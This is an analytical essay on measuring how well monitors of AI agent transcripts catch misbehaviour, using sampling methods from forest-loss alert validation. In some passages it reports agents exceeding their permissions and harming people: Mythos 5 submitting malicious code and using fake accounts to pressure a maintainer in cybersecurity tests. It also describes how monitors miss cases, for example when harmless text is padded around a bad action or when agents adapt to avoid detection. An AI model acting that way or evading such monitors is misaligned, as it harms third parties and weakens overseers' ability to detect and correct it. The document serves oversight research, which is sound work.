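Clearer evidence can help if it changes how people investigate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that approval prompts often show a command without its effect on the user's files, so users can't make an informed choice. Showing the effect is an easy improvement. But how well reviewers like a display is not a good test of it, because the interface that made people faster and more confident did not make them more accurate.

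In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) asked ten working security analysts to judge alerts from a set of 200. Some followed a four-stage process: they checked whether the alert was relevant, looked for related alerts, examined the affected machine's behaviour, and sought evidence that an attack had succeeded. These analysts were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate verdict. A second-tier analyst at the security centre set the correct answers, and a second-tier analyst had also drafted the process, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with one person's way of working.

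Asking reviewers to write down their reasons would also reveal weaknesses that can't be seen from the number of correct verdicts. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could seldom give a correct justification. They may have recognised familiar kinds of alarm, which would help little with misbehaviour nobody at the company has seen before.

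## Estimating false alarms and missed cases by sampling

Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of ten million transcripts. Reviewers read a random 500 of the flags and find 50 real cases. About 10% of the flags are therefore true, or about 1,000 in total. The reviewers still can't estimate recall, because those 1,000 could be nearly all the misbehaviour in the traffic or a hundredth of it.

The 500 have to be chosen at random, even for estimating precision. Anthropic's researchers read only transcripts that have passed through filters and a summariser, so the share of true cases they see is weak evidence of the first-stage monitor's precision.

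Measuring recall requires reading unflagged transcripts, almost all of which are harmless. If the monitor missed 900 cases among 9,990,000 unflagged transcripts, then one in every 11,100 of those transcripts is a missed case. A reviewer who read 600 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any missed cases. Finding three would take 33,300 readings on average, which is nearly 13 years of work for a team that reads 50 a week.

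Forest scientists have the same difficulty with rare clearings. Pontus Olofsson of NASA gives an extreme example in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*. If 2% of a region lost its forest, a map that shows no loss anywhere is 98% accurate but useless. Olofsson (2025) recommends sampling heavily where errors are likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

### Strata, weights and the estimate

The method is stratified random sampling, which Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, helped to make standard. It has four steps:

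1. Divide everything into groups, called strata, so that each unit belongs to exactly one.
2. Draw a random sample from each stratum. A unit's chance of selection is its inclusion probability. It must be known for every sampled unit and above zero for every unit in the population.
3. Label each sampled unit using evidence better than the map's or the monitor's.
4. Weight each sampled unit by the inverse of its inclusion probability, which is the number of units it stands for.

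If stratum h contains N_h units, and x_h of the n_h sampled units are positive, the estimated total number of positives is

T = Σ N_h × (x_h / n_h)

Writing p_h for x_h / n_h, the estimated variance of that total is

V = Σ N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h − 1)

The standard error is the square root of V, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The precision estimate uses only the flagged stratum. Recall is the estimated number of true cases among the flags, divided by T.

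Because the variance depends on the square of N_h, a little uncertainty about a huge stratum can outweigh the uncertainty from all the others. *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in countries that seek payments for reducing deforestation. Their intact forest is so much larger than their clearings that a few missed clearings in the sample can make the estimate very uncertain. A country may then be unable to prove that deforestation fell, and lose the payment.

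Doblas Prieto and colleagues describe the problem differently, warning that a design with only two strata, alerts and everything else, tends to underestimate misses badly. Both descriptions are right. Suppose 1,000 missed cases lie among 9.9 million transcripts and a team reads 300. About 97% of the time, the team finds none and estimates zero misses. About 3% of the time, it finds one, which represents 33,000 misses, so the estimate is 33 times too high. These estimates would average out to the correct number over many samples, but a team draws only one.

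The usual remedy is a third stratum, a buffer around the detected clearings. Olofsson explains that missed clearings typically lie close to mapped ones. A sample from this narrow band is more likely to include them, and each one carries less weight because the band is small. The 2020 paper recommends splitting large stable strata in this way but says the method needs more research.

Leaving out the weights can change the results a lot. Doblas Prieto and colleagues drew 498 points from each of three strata (alerts, a 200-metre buffer, and the remaining forest). RADD's recall was 92.1% with points counted equally and 84.9% with points weighted by area. Weighting changed JJ-FAST's precision much more, because the six false detections in its sample represented 0.21% of the forest area and the 102 correct ones represented 0.09%.

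JJ-FAST did so badly partly because the researchers had built the strata from other systems' alerts, so its false alarms could fall in the large strata, where each point carries a lot of weight. Reusing a sample like this is still worthwhile. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical global sampling methods for estimating area and map accuracy*, point out that a team can now produce several versions of a global map within days, and each needs checking against the real world. A developer could run a new monitor over an old labelled sample in the same way, as long as each transcript keeps its original weight.

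### How RADD's developers tested it

Reiche and colleagues checked RADD's 2019 alerts in the Congo Basin at 1,100 points, each a 10-metre pixel. They put 500 points inside alerts to get a good estimate of false alarms, 300 within 200 metres of an alert, and 300 in the rest of the forest.

They labelled each point by eye from monthly satellite mosaics at 3-metre resolution, supported by 10-metre images. Cloud often left them with one usable picture per quarter or half-year. Where there was no clear picture from 2019, they relied on the same radar images that RADD uses, so those labels were not independent of the system. They outlined and measured each disturbance they found that RADD had missed, so that they could calculate recall with and without disturbances smaller than RADD's 0.2-hectare minimum.

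| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 97.6% | 4.8 points |
| Recall, disturbances of at least 0.2 hectares | 95.0% | 25.8 points |
| Recall, all disturbances | 83.5% | 37.5 points |

The precision figure means that 488 of the 500 alert points were counted as correct. Reiche and colleagues included two doubtful groups in that count: 46 points where the trees had gone before 2019, and 24 ambiguous points on the edges of real clearings. Counting all 70 as errors would lower precision to 83.6%. For a ranger, 88.4% might be fairer, counting only the 46 old clearings as errors, because an edge pixel still leads to a real clearing. The published standard error differs from the 0.7 percentage points that the formula above gives for 12 errors in 500, so the researchers may have calculated theirs another way.

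The recall figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Taken at face value, the standard errors give 95% intervals of about 44% to 100% for the larger disturbances and about 10% to 100% for all disturbances.

The size of the outer stratum helps explain why. RADD's forest map covers 186 million hectares. If only half of that lay outside the buffer, each of the 300 outer points would represent about 310,000 hectares. RADD mapped about 775,000 hectares of disturbance in 2019, so one missed clearing among those points would have cut the estimated recall to about 71%. The published recall is 95%, which suggests that none of the outer points was a missed clearing.

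### GLAD in Peru and DIST-ALERT worldwide

GLAD's developers tested their alerts in Peru with 1,300 samples, stratified to target the areas the system was most likely to get wrong. *GLAD near-real time forest alerts* (Hansen, Pickens and colleagues, 2018) reports results for all samples and for a subset that excludes single-detection alerts and the edges of clearings.

| | All samples | Without edges and single detections |
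|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.5% (±2.0) | 99.0% (±0.7) |
| Recall, all forest | 67.0% (±7.4) | 69.7% (±9.0) |
| Recall, primary forest | 77.6% (±16.2) | 84.9% (±22.0) |
| Recall, secondary forest | 56.4% (±7.0) | 54.5% (±7.9) |

So 13.5% of the alerts were false. Weisse's *A Closer Look at the Brazil GLAD Alerts* reports that 9.5 of those percentage points lay on the edges of clearings, where a 30-metre pixel contains both forest and cleared land. She adds that the false share falls to 1% for confirmed alerts, but the developers' table shows that this figure also excludes the edges, so confirmation alone doesn't explain the whole drop.

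GLAD's 13.5% looks much worse than RADD's 2.4% because the two assessments treated edges differently. Without its edge errors, GLAD's false share would be about 4%. If RADD's 24 ambiguous edge points counted as errors, its share would rise to 7.2%. Anyone who compares two monitors needs to check for similar differences, such as one team counting an action with unclear permission as misbehaviour when the other does not.

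GLAD missed about a third of the forest loss. Weisse attributes most of the misses to secondary forest, which has regrown after earlier clearing, because the developers tuned the algorithm for primary forest. That explanation is sensible, but the estimate for primary forest is too uncertain to firmly establish that the miss rates differ. The same laboratory's annual map of forest loss misses less. Global Forest Watch's *How accurate is accurate enough?* reports 13% false positives and 12% false negatives for the map worldwide, based on 1,500 sample blocks. The two tests cover different areas, which may explain some of the gap, but the annual map also uses a year of images, while an alert may use one or two.

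GLAD's *DIST-ALERT* page also links to an accuracy and area assessment for 2023, along with the sample's strata and reference imagery, so outsiders can check the labels. The system measures both loss of vegetation cover and any change in the land's appearance beyond its normal range. A detection could be correct by one measure and false by the other, so each needs its own accuracy figures.

AI developers usually cannot publish confidential transcripts, but they could publish three counts for each stratum: the total number of transcripts, the number people read and the number of bad cases those people found. An outsider could recalculate recall from these counts.

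### Ten million transcripts

The RADD design applies directly to the monitor that flagged 10,000 of ten million transcripts. Suppose the team uses the 90,000 transcripts that scored just below the threshold as its buffer, then reads 500, 300 and 300 transcripts from the three strata. At 50 transcripts a week, the reading takes 22 weeks.

| Stratum | Transcripts | Read | Bad cases found | Each reading stands for | Estimated bad cases |
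|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Buffer | 90,000 | 300 | 3 | 300 | 900 |
| Rest | 9,900,000 | 300 | 0 | 33,000 | 0 |

The estimated total is 1,900 bad cases, of which the monitor flagged 1,000, so estimated recall is 53%. The variance formula gives the total a standard error of about 535. The same method, applied to the ratio, gives recall a standard error of about 15 percentage points and a 95% interval from 24% to 81%.

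That interval is far too narrow. The sample from the rest contained no bad cases, so p_h is zero and the formula gives this stratum a variance of zero, as if 300 harmless transcripts proved that all 9.9 million are harmless.

The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit on the share of bad cases. If a share p of a stratum is bad, the chance of finding no bad cases in n random readings is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 readings with no bad cases, the team can be 95% confident only that the bad share is below 1%.

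One per cent of 9.9 million is 99,000 transcripts. If the monitor had missed that many, the total would be 100,900 and recall would be about 1%. The sample is therefore compatible with a monitor that catches half of all misbehaviour or almost none.

RADD's outer stratum has the same weakness. If that stratum covered half of the forest map and none of its 300 points contained a missed clearing, RADD could still have missed up to 930,000 hectares, more than it mapped that year.

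A large population doesn't make it harder to estimate a rate. *Satellite imagery reveals increasing volatility in human night-time activity* checked maps with more than 635 million units, each one pixel in one year, using about 2,000 labelled units for each of two assessments. But recall depends on the number of missed cases and the number of true flags. A 1% limit on the rate of missed cases allows ten times as many of them in a population ten times as large, while the number of true flags may be small.

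### What narrows the range

Reading more cases improves the estimates, but slowly. In the next table, the estimates for the flags and the buffer stay fixed, and the sample from the rest is assumed to contain no bad cases.

| Transcripts read from the rest | Most misses compatible with finding none | Lowest compatible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99,000 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 30,000 | 990 | 35% |
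| 300,000 | 99 | 50% |

Moving readings from one stratum to another makes little difference. If the team read only 100 flags and used the other 400 readings on items the monitor had not flagged, the lowest recall compatible with the sample would rise from 1% to about 2%, and the estimate of precision would get worse.

Misbehaviour is plausibly rarer in the rest than in the buffer, where scores are higher, but this doesn't help because the estimated share in the buffer is also 1%. The team might go further and extrapolate from the tenfold fall in the share of bad cases between the flags and the buffer. Another tenfold fall would put the share in the rest at 0.1%. That would mean 9,900 missed cases and a recall of 8%, far below the 53% in the point estimate.

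A better way to narrow the range is to exclude transcripts in which the harm was impossible. An agent without file access cannot delete files, so if 9 million of the 9.9 million transcripts came from such agents, the team could leave them out when measuring recall for destructive deletions. Suppose the counts in the example were all deletions. If the team read 300 of the remaining 900,000 transcripts and found none, it could estimate at most 9,000 misses and a recall of at least 9%. With 3,000 readings, the minimum would be 36%. The team must base the exclusion on each agent's actual permissions, because a transcript may be wrong about what the agent could access.

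A stronger model can also read more transcripts than people can. Suppose it screens 30,000 transcripts from the rest, and people check the ones it picks out and find no real cases. If the model would recognise 90% of bad cases, there could be up to about 1,100 misses, and recall is at least 33%. If it would recognise only 10%, the limit rises to 9,900 misses and the minimum recall falls to 8%. These limits depend on the second model's recall on cases the first monitor missed, which may be much lower than its recall on a benchmark because both models may miss the same kinds of cases.

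Planted test cases avoid the problem of rarity altogether, but they measure recall only for the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to plant.

### When a buffer based on score fails

A buffer of transcripts just below the threshold is useful only if missed cases tend to score in that range. They probably do when a transcript contains something suspicious but too little evidence for a higher score. Missed cases are unlikely to fall in the buffer if the monitor misinterprets what happened, as when Mythos 5's reasoning led Anthropic's offline monitor to classify a real attack as simulated. The monitor may then give the whole transcript a very low score, which puts it among the 9.9 million.

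The same can happen with misbehaviour that the monitor's instructions do not mention, or with an agent with information about what the monitor checks for. A separate problem is that coarse scores may leave too few transcripts with intermediate scores to fill a buffer, for example if a monitor gives nearly every unflagged transcript a 1 out of 10.

The samples in the example don't even establish that bad cases are more common in the buffer than in the rest. If they were equally common, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three bad cases found in two samples of 300 each came from the buffer.

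Forest scientists define their buffer by distance on the ground, regardless of the pixels' scores. The closest equivalent for transcripts would be sessions from the same task or project as a flagged session, or from other agents that the flagged agent started. If a confusing instruction led an agent to misbehave in one session, agents given the same instruction in other sessions may have misbehaved too.

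A team can also build a stratum from transcripts on which two monitors disagree. A good stratum for finding incidents like the one with Mythos 5 would be transcripts that score low when the monitor sees the agent's reasoning and high when it doesn't. Other strata could contain sessions in which agents used passwords, changed permissions or contacted outside servers. The team has to fix the strata before drawing the sample and assign each transcript to only one.

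### Records that the sample leaves out

None of these calculations applies to transcripts that had no chance of being selected. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, for example, missed the fourth incident because the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts overlooked the set that contained it. Anthropic says it used an agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

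Those transcripts had an inclusion probability of zero. Even if Anthropic had examined the 141,000 transcripts in its search perfectly, or calculated a very narrow confidence interval from them, it would still have counted three incidents instead of four.

The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, including all those from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs of agents started by other agents. Its first stage kept only the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This resembles ruling out cases where the harm was impossible, since an agent without internet access cannot break into an outside company. However, the first stage would miss any transcript where internet access left no sign it could recognise.

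The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful but small test. The 95% interval for its recall runs from about 40% to 100%. All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are a poor guide to how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

Random sampling could not realistically show whether the first stage missed a few serious incidents. That stage set aside about 472 million transcripts. To be 95% confident that no more than ten of them contained a serious incident, people would have to read about 140 million at random and find none. For events this rare, a developer has to rely on targeted searches and good records of which agents had access to what.

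Some activity leaves no record to search. Forest analysts have this problem when cloud hides the ground. Amy Pickens, who leads DIST-ALERT, says in the University of Maryland's *UMD researchers create first system to track near-real-time changes* that "if we don't see the ground, we don't know whether disturbances have happened". Mapping cloudy areas as undisturbed would overstate what was observed, so it is more accurate to mark them as unobserved.

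Developers can do the same for missing transcripts. They can estimate how many are missing by comparing the number of stored sessions with an independent count, such as billing records for model use. If 100,000 sessions left no transcript, developers should report that number beside their estimate of recall. They should not assume those sessions resemble the rest, because the fault or setting that stopped the logging may also have switched off other safeguards.

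## Ground truth: field visits, better images and planted test cases

Estimates of precision and recall compare a system's output with reference labels, which are assumed to be correct. If the labels are wrong, a larger sample reduces random error but leaves the estimate biased. Good labels need better evidence than the system had, preferably evidence that isn't misleading in the same cases.

Labelling errors distort recall estimates most when they occur among unflagged cases, because there are so many unflagged cases. In the earlier example, a monitor flags 10,000 of ten million transcripts, with 1,000 true cases among the flags and 900 among the rest, so its recall is 53%. If reviewers mislabel one in 1,000 harmless unflagged transcripts as bad, they add about 10,000 false misses to the estimated total, and the estimated recall falls to about 8%. A second person should therefore check every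 apparent miss before it counts.

The opposite mistake makes the monitor look better than it is. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the true cases the monitor flagged but only half of those it missed, because the same features mislead both the reviewers and the monitor. The estimated recall then rises to 67%.

### Finer images, later images and doubtful pixels

Forest scientists usually check an alert against a finer image. The 3-metre images that Reiche and colleagues used to check RADD can show the small gaps that selective logging leaves in the canopy. Because they came from optical satellites, they also don't share the radar's sensitivity to moisture. Where cloud blocked the optical view, the researchers had only RADD's own radar images, which are coarser and have the same sensitivity to moisture as the alerts.

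Later images help to rule out haze and noise, but they can come too late. At the logging site in the Central African Republic where the canopy closed within two months, someone with one clear image every half-year could easily have called a correct alert false. Even when a late image does show the loss, it doesn't show when the trees went.

Pixels on the edge of a clearing may be ambiguous even in a perfect image. Reiche and colleagues did not count such pixels as false alarms because, they argued, an alert system should detect new clearings, not measure their area.

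That choice does not suit someone who adds up alert pixels to estimate the area lost. It can also raise the measured precision but never lower it, so publishing the result with and without the choice would be more informative.

Transcripts have edge cases too. For example, an agent told to clean up one folder might also delete a temporary file just outside it. Reviewers need a way to mark a case as unclear, and the team should decide how to count unclear cases before it knows which monitor the decision would favour.

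### What patrols find on the ground

People who visit a site can find evidence that satellites miss. Global Forest Watch's *Supplied with Tech, Indigenous Forest Monitors Curb Deforestation* (2021) describes a forest monitor in Loreto, Peru, who uses her smartphone to see alerts inside her community's boundary. She and her colleagues walk to the spot, find the stumps, take photographs and report back to the community.

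Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, tested patrols like these in a randomised trial with 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. They assigned 39 of the communities to the programme by public lottery, and each of those chose three monitors. The programme trained the monitors, sent them satellite alerts every month and paid them for a monthly patrol, regardless of how many clearings they reported. The communities then decided whether to confront the people responsible, call the authorities or do nothing.

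Only 36 of the 39 communities in the treatment group took part. Of the other three, one was heavily invested in logging and not interested, and two were so close to illegal activity that programme staff could not reach them safely. Field checks can therefore be missing from the places where they matter most. The researchers kept all 39 in that group when they calculated the effect, so these gaps did not distort the comparison.

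Each participating community's monitors filed between 16 and 699 reports of deforestation, with a median of 195. The monthly number of reports doubled over the first year, although the monitors did not patrol more often or walk further. Slough and colleagues think the monitors were learning where to look. The count of confirmed cases can therefore rise because monitors search better, even if clearing has not increased. The same can happen when a team reviews agent transcripts.

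The reports cannot be used to estimate the alerts' precision or recall, because they mix clearings that set off an alert with others that the monitors found on the way, some of them smaller than the alerts' 30-metre pixels. The monitors also chose their own routes, so the places they visited were not a random sample. The clearings they found on the way are still a good source of examples of what the alerts miss.

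### Whether alerts save forest

Because only the treatment group had patrols, Slough and colleagues measured forest loss in both groups from satellite data.

| | Difference in forest loss per community | 95% confidence interval | Relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | −8.4 hectares | −19.4 to +2.6 | −52% |
| Second year | −3.3 hectares | −13.6 to +7.0 | −21% |

Rainforest Foundation US (2021), which designed and ran the programme, announced the results as drops of 52% and 21%. Those are the best estimates, but both intervals include zero. The first-year interval ranges from a complete halt to a 16% increase.

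Some evidence suggests the effect was real. The first-year reduction was largest, at 22 hectares, in the half of the communities with the most past clearing, though the interval for that estimate also just includes zero. The trial was one of six coordinated experiments on community monitoring of shared natural resources, and the average effect across all six was smaller than in Peru but very unlikely to be due to chance. The weaker result in Peru's second year may partly reflect a government campaign against coca growing, which seems to have reduced clearing in some of the control communities.

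The trial does not show what the alerts achieved on their own, because the communities received alerts, training and pay together. Other evidence suggests that alerts do little unless someone uses them. The University of Maryland summarises a study of subscriptions to GLAD alerts for particular areas of tropical forest. The researchers excluded subscriptions by academics and by staff of the World Resources Institute, which runs Global Forest Watch, and those covering more than a million square kilometres. Making alerts available did not by itself lower the chance of forest loss. In Africa, however, forest within the subscribed areas was 18% less likely to be lost after someone subscribed, compared with average levels in 2011–2016, a reduction of about 495 square kilometres a year. The study found no robust effect in Asia or South America.

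This study was observational, and people may have hired more rangers at the same time as they subscribed, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of the alerts. The lack of a clear effect in South America does not contradict the Peruvian trial, since a subscription doesn't come with paid patrols. Brazil also had its own alert service, DETER, long before GLAD existed, so GLAD may have added little there.

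### Why a transcript is harder to check

Unlike a forest analyst, a reviewer who doubts a flag often has only the text the monitor has already read. Reading it more carefully can correct a misunderstanding but cannot supply facts missing from the transcript.

Motive is the hardest thing to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by acting obviously sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour.

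Language models add two further complications. A model that deceives someone in a fictional scenario may only be playing the part it was given. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. Smith and colleagues recommend testing the model in closely related situations to see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic did something similar when it reran parts of the break-ins with altered evidence.

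These difficulties are much smaller for labels about events. Whether an agent deleted a directory, for example, does not depend on what it believed. A team can therefore label the action first and judge the motive separately, with less certainty. This doesn't help with OpenAI's highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming and so requires judging the agent's aims.

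### Logs, files and the people involved

System logs and changed files are the closest equivalent to a finer image. If an agent reports that all its tests passed, a reviewer can run them again. A server's log can show which files an agent deleted, regardless of what the agent reported. But logs have gaps, as Anthropic found when it could not confirm which cluster jobs an agent had meant to delete. An agent with enough access might also alter the logs, so developers should store them where agents can't change them. Even a complete log seldom shows whether an action was allowed.

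Outsiders sometimes have records of what an agent did, too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer and the hosting service could confirm such events without seeing the agent's transcript.

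The person who gave the agent its task often knows best whether an action was permitted. But users may not know everything the agent did, and they may forget what they approved or not want to admit they gave a careless instruction. Asking soon helps, and so does asking a specific question, such as whether the agent had permission to delete a particular directory. Reviewers should ask before they reveal the monitor's verdict, because people may simply agree with it.

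### Expert panels

Several experts can correct one another's slips. If three people each judge 80% of cases correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If a misleading transcript fools all three, the majority is no better than one person. Agreement within a panel therefore usefully shows that its members apply the rules the same way, but they can all be wrong.

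AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs and describes them as affecting real people and organisations. AISI considers the incident serious but says it caused no real-world harm. Both descriptions can be right, since a maintainer can lose time to fake accounts even if the malicious code never runs. Two reviewers limited to yes or no on "Did this cause harm?" might well have given different answers.

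How the experts' cases were chosen matters as much as how well the experts judge them. Anthropic reports that, for some of the models that score its training and tests, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand. They picked a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the scores, and saw few important misses. This is better evidence than reading only flagged transcripts would provide, but estimating recall from it would require knowing how many transcripts came from each method and each transcript's chance of being picked.

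### What seeded cases measure

Planted cases have known answers, but they may be easier to catch than real misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledged that the test was in several ways easier for the monitor than real use.

In Anthropic's April results, the detection rate varied with the choice of test cases. Its completion-only monitor flagged 96% of a set of reasoning samples that Anthropic had selected for stealth from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. When Anthropic removed direct discussion of the hidden task, the monitor flagged 97%. It flagged only 72% of a third set, for which Anthropic prompted a model to play a misaligned character and write reasoning about high-stakes work.

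The cases in the third set may not be harder in themselves. That set consisted of single turns, while the other two contained whole conversations, which give the monitor several chances to catch a problem. A monitor that catches 72% of single turns would catch 98% of conversations with three such turns if its misses were independent.

The result also depended on what counted as a true case. In some of the texts the monitor missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic says some of these signals were clear enough that it would want to catch them. A developer that counted only decisions to take a harmful action would leave those texts out and probably report a higher detection rate for the same monitor.

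The monitor that also reads prompts gave even more varied results. The table compares its first version with the later one, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A token is a piece of text that is on average slightly shorter than a word, so 200,000 tokens is roughly the length of two novels.

| Test cases | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
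| 69 transcripts in which Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task | 70% | 93% |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| A hard benchmark | 90% | 87% |
| The same, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |

The choice of test can change which version looks better. The later version did much better on the side tasks but slightly worse on the hard benchmark and the real transcripts. Neither small difference means much. The hard benchmark has only 20 transcripts, which Anthropic ran three times each. On the real transcripts, five out of seven is compatible with a recall anywhere from 29% to 96%. These are the most relevant cases in the table, but there are too few of them to show which version is better.

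Anthropic says the last row is less like its own set-up, because it runs the monitor many times during a session. This is a good defence for the most common agent programs, where the monitor checks a quarter of exchanges and so will usually run again before much harmless text follows a bad action. The defence is weaker where the monitor samples only 0.2% of the traffic, because the next check, if there is one, will probably come much later.

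The row above it matters more for ordinary use, because any long session puts a lot of harmless text before a late action. On the hard benchmark, that text reduced the later version's recall from 87% to 63%. But on a mixed set of Anthropic's test transcripts, the later version flagged 87% whether 200,000 or 400,000 tokens came first. Length evidently lowers recall more for some kinds of case than for others.

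A monitor's overall recall depends on the mix of cases, which nobody knows. If a monitor catches 97% of one type of case and 32% of another, its overall recall is 84% when real misbehaviour is 80% the first type and 20% the second, and 45% when those proportions are reversed. An average over whatever tests a developer has is therefore hard to interpret, so it is better to publish each result separately.

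Developers can make planted cases more realistic by starting from real sessions and changing only the harmful part, which keeps the task's tools, length and style the same. They can then ask reviewers to pick out the planted transcripts from a set that also includes real ones. If reviewers can do this using signs unrelated to the misbehaviour, such as unnaturally tidy file names, the monitor may be relying on those signs too.

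### GovAI's criticism of published tests

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the two companies have published. It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic's trial with five planted transcripts is a partial exception, but it is far too small to answer the criticism. OpenAI's monitoring caught everything employees reported, but GovAI argues that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

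It recommends that companies:

1. Report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what share of synthetic attacks the monitoring system sends to human review.
3. Report what share of those the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are meant to represent.

Outsiders could multiply the first three figures to get a rough overall recall, which may be far lower than the first monitor's score. The fifth recommendation is the hardest to meet, because nobody has a collection of real sabotage attempts to copy.

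Companies should also publish the number of test transcripts behind each percentage and the share of harmless transcripts that reach reviewers. Without the second figure, a company could raise its recall by sending reviewers far more than they can read.

### Estimating misses from two sources

Staff reports can confirm individual flags. If staff and the monitor find cases independently, the overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in a second catch are marked.

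Let n₁ be the number of true cases the monitor found, n₂ the number that employees reported, and m the number found by both. The share of employees' cases that the monitor also found, m/n₂, is an estimate of its recall. Dividing n₁ by that share gives the estimated total:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the monitor found 60 cases and employees reported 20, including 15 that the monitor had also found. The monitor's estimated recall is 15/20, or 75%, so the estimated total is 60/0.75, or 80. The two sources found 65 different cases between them, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

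OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees reported. Then m equals n₂, so N equals n₁, and the estimated number of missed cases is zero. The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of reports. If the monitor caught all of five reported cases, its recall could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. With 20 reports the lower limit would be 86%, and with 100 it would be 97%.

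Even 100 reports would not be enough if employees and the monitor tended to notice the same cases. In the next example, the monitor catches 95% of obvious cases and 20% of subtle ones, while employees notice 40% of obvious cases and almost none of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All cases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by the monitor (n₁) | 95 | 80 | 175 |
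| Reported by employees (n₂) | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both (m) | 38 | 1 | 39 |
| Estimated total (N) | 100 | 400 | 202 |

The last column gives an estimated recall of 87%, but the monitor's true recall is 35%. The formula applies the monitor's success rate on employee-reported cases to all cases. Most of the reported cases are obvious ones, which the monitor catches more often, so the formula overstates recall and understates the number of misses.

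Separate estimates for obvious and subtle cases give the right total here. But the estimate for subtle cases depends on a single case that both sources found, and without it the formula would divide by zero. Someone also has to sort the cases into obvious and subtle, and nobody can sort cases that haven't been found.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor misses in open-ended real traffic, and that it will need more targeted tests to do so.

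The two sources can also influence each other directly. If employees hear about a flag and then report the same incident, the overlap will be too large and the monitor will look too good. If they don't report an incident because the security team has already contacted them, the overlap will be too small. Recording when each report arrived, and whether the person already knew about the flag, would reveal both problems.

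A second source is most useful if it relies on different signs of misbehaviour than the monitor does. Besides staff reports, Anthropic lists later code reviews, cybersecurity detection systems and user complaints as ways to discover misbehaviour. A detection system can flag unexplained changes to access permissions whether or not the transcript looks suspicious, so its overlap with the monitor would be more informative than the overlap between the monitor and employees who read the agent's own account of its work.

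## Keeping thresholds valid as behaviour and monitors change

A well-chosen threshold can become wrong if misbehaviour becomes more or less common, harmless work changes, developers alter the monitor or its filters, or agents start to misbehave in ways that are harder to catch.

### How each change appears in the data

Suppose a monitor scores a million transcripts a week, and 100 of them are bad. The monitor has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Each row below changes one thing.

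| Change | True flags | False flags | All flags | Precision | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47% | 10 |
| Misbehaviour becomes half as common | 45 | 100 | 145 | 31% | 5 |
| New harmless work doubles the false-positive rate | 90 | 200 | 290 | 31% | 10 |
| A new filter discards half of all flags | 45 | 50 | 95 | 47% | 55 |
| Agents adapt, and recall falls to 45% | 45 | 100 | 145 | 31% | 55 |

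The new filter is the easiest to identify because the count drops on the day the developer installs it, and stored transcripts that used to reach reviewers no longer do. When harmless work changes, stored transcripts still get their old scores, and the extra false flags often come from one project or tool.

The monitor raises the same flags whether misbehaviour has become rarer or agents have adapted to avoid detection, but it misses five cases in the first situation and 55 in the second. Old test cases can't show which has happened, because the monitor still catches the old behaviour. The team needs other evidence, such as incidents that staff report or a second monitor that relies on different signs. Without it, the team may conclude that a new model behaves better when the model is only harder to catch.

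Several changes can also happen at once, as they may have when the flag rate of one of Anthropic's monitors rose from 0.3% to 1%.

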